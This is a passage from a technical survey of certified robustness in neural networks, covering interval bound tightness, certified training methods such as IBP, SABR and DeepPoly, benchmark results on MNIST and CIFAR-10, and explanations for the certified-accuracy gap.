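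Neural ODEs suit boundary analysis better because they are injective and preserve dimension. A neural ODE's output is the final state of a system that starts at the input and follows a differential equation defined by a network, so running the equation backwards recovers the input. For a two-dimensional neural ODE whose trajectories form a spiral, Liang and colleagues proved a safety property by dividing the boundary of the input set into 16 pieces, whereas the whole set needed 49 pieces. Including failed attempts with coarser divisions, the boundary method took 516 seconds and the whole-set method took 1,856.

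*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) combines boundary analysis with an interval method. The resulting boxes are looser than enclosures made from zonotopes or star sets (a more flexible way to represent polytopes), but take less time to compute.

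## How large the gap is in trained networks

In networks trained to classify images, box bounds range from almost exact to about a thousand times too wide, depending on the training method. The methods that make the bounds almost exact also make the networks less accurate, and researchers disagree about why.

### Measuring tightness

Mao and colleagues, in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure the stepwise gap by a ratio they call tightness:

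τ = (radius of the box hull of the exact output set) / (radius of the box from box analysis).

Each output has its own τ, which is 1 if the bounds are exact and close to 0 if they are very loose. In the running example, the true range has width 2 and the computed interval has width 5, so τ is 0.4. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number doesn't change τ in a linear network, because it scales both widths equally.

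For two linear layers with no activation between them, the true radius is |W₂W₁| r and the radius of the computed bound is |W₂| |W₁| r. In a ReLU network, the true radius is hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues use a local version, the limit of τ as the box around an input shrinks to a point. On a small enough box, each ReLU is either active throughout or inactive throughout (unless its input is exactly 0 at the centre). The network is therefore affine on that box, and the linear formulas apply once the inactive neurons are removed.

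The boxes used in benchmarks are larger, but typically only about 1% of neurons are unstable on them. Mao and colleagues compared local tightness with the exact value for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The average relative error was at most about 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

### Width and depth before training

A network starts training with random weights, and its box bounds are already loose. Suppose two linear layers have independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, and there are d neurons between them. Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the expected radii is close to

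√(π/(2d))

when d is large. Each input affects each output along d paths, one through each hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of two weights. These products have random signs and largely cancel, so the size of their sum grows only like √d. Box analysis adds their absolute values, and that total grows like d. With 500 hidden neurons, τ is about 0.056, which makes the computed box about 18 times too wide. For a wide two-layer ReLU network, τ is larger by a factor of about √2.

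Depth reduces τ more than width does because the reductions multiply across layers. For L linear layers with at least d neurons in every hidden layer, τ is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six linear layers of width 500 therefore have a τ below 0.0002. Changing the scale of the initial weights does not affect τ. In measurements on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, τ also falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, both with and without ReLUs.

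### When linear layers have exact bounds

Two linear layers have exact box bounds on every input box if and only if, for each input j and output i, the products

W₂[i, k] · W₁[k, j]

never have opposite signs for different hidden neurons k. Some products may be zero. Under this condition nothing cancels. Nonnegative weights satisfy it, but so do some networks with negative weights.

The condition is very restrictive if none of the weights is zero. In any two rows and two columns of the product matrix W₂W₁, the signs of three entries determine the sign of the fourth. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely. For any two outputs, either every input moves both in the same direction or every input moves them in opposite directions. This rules out, for example, a classifier in which one pixel raises both the cat and dog scores while another raises the cat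 score and lowers the dog score.

Zero weights make exact bounds possible in more cases. For example, a network that computes (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) has exact bounds if its hidden layer holds x₁ and x₂ separately, because each input then reaches each output along only one path. Keeping paths separate can take more neurons, which is one reason width helps tighten the bounds.

Mao and colleagues have a second result in favour of wide layers. Suppose all the data lie in a randomly oriented 100-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. One linear layer can compress each data point to 100 numbers, and a second can restore it exactly. But if the input is a box of radius ε, the smallest box containing every possible output has an expected radius of about 8ε, and box analysis gives about 64ε. A layer as wide as the input could pass every coordinate through and keep the radius at ε.

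### How training on box bounds changes a network

Certified training uses a sound analysis during training to make the finished network easier to verify. For each training image, IBP training computes box bounds on the class scores, then computes the loss for the worst scores those bounds allow. Adversarial training instead searches the input box for a perturbed image that the network handles badly, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains on that image without computing output bounds.

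Training with the box loss favours encodings with little cancellation. For example, x and 2x − x give the same ordinary loss, but IBP training favours x because its box bounds are tighter.

This changes only how the function is encoded, so it does not worsen the fit to the data. But some useful functions need contributions that cancel, and IBP training penalizes those too, so it favours functions that don't need cancellation, even if they fit the data less well. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove, under several assumptions about the gradients, that a small training step to reduce the extra loss caused by the perturbation does not lower τ.

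Local tightness was also measured in a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust.

| Training method | ε | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
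| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on box bounds, and its accuracies come from an earlier paper. SABR computes box bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example, so its loss is not a sound upper bound. This does not affect the certificates, which a separate verifier produces after training.

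The comparison has no row for ordinary training, but in an experiment with another small network, Mao and colleagues reduced the PGD perturbation to as little as 0.00001, at which point adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training. PGD training barely changed the tightness across the whole range.

At each radius, the tighter networks are less accurate on unperturbed images. At 8/255, they have higher certified accuracy. This does not hold at 2/255, where IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy of the three methods that use box bounds, despite a tightness of only 0.033. The verifier combines tighter relaxations with branch and bound, so it does not need tight box bounds.

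The effect of depth also suggests that tight bounds limit what a network can learn. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers. The share of training images that box analysis could certify peaked at seven layers, although deeper networks can represent more functions. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. Widening the network steadily increased the certified share and gradually reduced tightness.

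### The accuracy of certified networks

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best result at 60.5%, when ordinary networks already exceeded 95% accuracy. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues put certified accuracy at under 63% and ordinary accuracy at over 99%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos have since reached 64.54% at ε = 2/255 in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods of certified training are built on box bounds.

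Certified training normally uses CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is much simpler than the most accurate ordinary networks, so comparing certified networks with those would be unfair. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the accuracy of CNN7 after ordinary training. The table compares it with the networks of Kaulen and colleagues that have the highest certified accuracy.

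| Dataset and ε | Ordinary training: accuracy | Certified training: accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Plain IBP training dates from 2018 but, with better initialization and tuning, it produced the best certified accuracy in the table for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

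They also criticize the usual practice of publishing one result per method, since each method can trade accuracy for certified accuracy. With SABR at 2/255, for example, they obtained 81.96% accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy. Like earlier researchers, they chose the training settings using the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate validation images, the results were almost always worse, so the scores in the table are somewhat optimistic.

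### Where the accuracy goes

This table splits the *CTBENCH* results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 into four groups of test images. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the adversarial loss and the box loss.

| Test images | PGD | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 11.33% | 32.51% | 21.18% |
| Classified correctly, but an attack succeeds | 16.26% | 11.39% | 11.13% |
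| No attack succeeds, but no proof either | about 72.41% | 0.11% | 3.28% |
| Proved robust | about 0% | 55.99% | 64.41% |

The zero for PGD is an estimate from ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds. For the IBP network, the verifier settles nearly every image, and the main problem is that the network misclassifies a third of the images before any perturbation.

Loose box bounds are mostly a problem during training. An exact verifier could raise the IBP network's certified accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points, and the MTL-IBP network's by at most 3.28.

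Much of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy remains even without requiring a proof. Ordinary accuracy is 91.27%, but the PGD network, whose robustness does not have to be proved, withstands the attacks on only 72.41% of the images. That drop accounts for about 19 of the 27 points between ordinary accuracy and the best certified accuracy. Requiring a proof lowers accuracy by the other 8 points or so, for this architecture and these training methods. The true reduction may be smaller, since stronger attacks might succeed on more of the PGD network's images.

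### Does the impossibility theorem explain the gap?

In their 2021 preprint, Mirman and colleagues argue that their negative result explains the gap seen in practice. They write that the approximation theorems do not explain this gap and even contradict it. Later in the preprint, they say only that their result helps to explain the gap. The abstract of the 2022 version does not mention an explanation.

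The theorem does not support the stronger claim. Its corollary about three points rules out a network with box proofs at every radius up to the decision boundary, but it does not rule out box proofs at one fixed radius, which is what benchmarks use. If differently labelled images in a finite dataset are always more than 2ε apart, measured by the pixel that differs most, the boxes of radius ε around them do not overlap across classes. The interval universal approximation theorem then implies that some ReLU network has box proofs at radius ε for all of them.

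The theorem about networks with one hidden layer concerns fixed radii, but CNN7 has seven layers, and its scores need not equal the labels.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) draw the opposite conclusion from the approximation theorem in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. They take it to show that current certified training is far from its theoretical limit. Hwang and colleagues likewise conclude that provably robust networks have no fundamental limit on their expressiveness.

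This is right about what networks can represent, but it does not show what a network of practical size can learn. A network with box proofs around every training image may also do badly on new images. Baader and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They called the gap poorly understood and asked whether the limits of convex relaxations cause it.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Jovanović and colleagues found that training with a tighter relaxation can give worse certified results, which suggests that loose bounds are not the only problem. They first measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network by the area under the curve of certified images against perturbation size. CROWN was much tighter, scoring 3.36 against 0.73 for box analysis. But when they used each relaxation for both training and certification at ε = 0.3, box analysis certified 86.8% of the images and CROWN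 only 70.2%.

A third relaxation, hBox, shows that the optimizer is part of the cause. hBox tracks linear relations exactly until it reaches an unstable ReLU, where it switches to box bounds. It is never looser than box analysis, so on any given network it certifies every image that box analysis does. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox would therefore give at least as high a certified accuracy as training with box, but in practice it gave 83.7%, about 3 points lower.

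Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of the training loss. With some tighter relaxations, the loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, and it can depend on the weights in a more complicated way. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, illustrate the first problem with the network

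ReLU(x + w) + 1

on [−1, 1], where w is the parameter to be trained. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN, picks one of two lower lines for the ReLU, whichever leaves less area. If w is at most 0, it picks the flat line and gets the correct bound, 1. If w is slightly above 0, it switches to the sloping line and the bound drops to w. The gradient at w = 0.1 gives no hint that the bound is 1 on the other side of zero. Box analysis gives the correct bound for all these values of w, so its loss has no jump.

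Balauca and colleagues smooth out such jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. On a small network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 36.72% to 38.95%, compared with 37.69% for standard IBP training. On a network with 1.25 million parameters, a faster version of the method reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

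Optimization therefore explains part of the gap, at least at small radii. At 8/255, standard IBP training of the small network was still better, with 25.72% against 22.19%. DeepPoly also takes too much computation to train the much larger CNN7, so the highest certified accuracies still come from box-based methods. Tighter relaxations also have limits, which Mao and colleagues proved even for multi-neuron relaxations.

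### Uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, propose that certified accuracy is also limited by Bayes error, which is unrelated to relaxations. Bayes error is the smallest error rate any classifier can achieve. Some errors are unavoidable because some images do not have a certain label. For example, a blurred animal may look like a cat but be a dog seen from behind. A robust classifier must also give the same label to everything in the box around an image, which increases the error where classes lie close together.

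From this they estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. They compare this limit with SABR's 62.84% at 2/255. If the estimate is right, the current record of 64.54% can rise by only about 3 points.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with adversarial training results. Zhang and Sun derive their limit independently of the classification algorithm, so it should also apply to networks whose robustness has not been proven. Yet the PGD network in CTBENCH withstands the attacks on 72.41% of the images. If the limit at this radius really is 67.49%, the attacks must have missed a successful perturbation for about 5% of the test images. This is possible, but the estimated limit may also be too low, since the true distribution of images and labels has to be estimated from data.

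### Forced loss and encoding loss

None of these studies separates the imprecision that a non-injective function causes in every network that computes it from the imprecision that comes from the encoding. Non-injectivity alone cannot explain why tightness differs between training methods, since every CIFAR-10 classifier is non-injective, whether its tightness is 0.001 or 0.977.

Local tightness covers only tiny boxes on which the network is affine, so it can completely miss imprecision that no network for the same function can avoid. For example, every network for |x| is imprecise on some interval, but ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, has local tightness 1 at every x except 0, because only one ReLU is active at a time.

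With more inputs, forced loss can affect local tightness too. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the maximum of two inputs. Where x₁ is larger, the output is x₁, but box analysis adds the radius of x₂ to that of x₁ − x₂, so τ is 1/3. Where x₂ is larger, τ is 1. No ReLU network for the maximum has τ equal to 1 on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂. To change slope there, the network needs a ReLU that switches between inactive and active along that line. On the side where this ReLU is active, its output depends on both inputs, although the maximum depends on only one. Forced loss may therefore account for some of the low tightness of trained networks, but the published values do not show how much.
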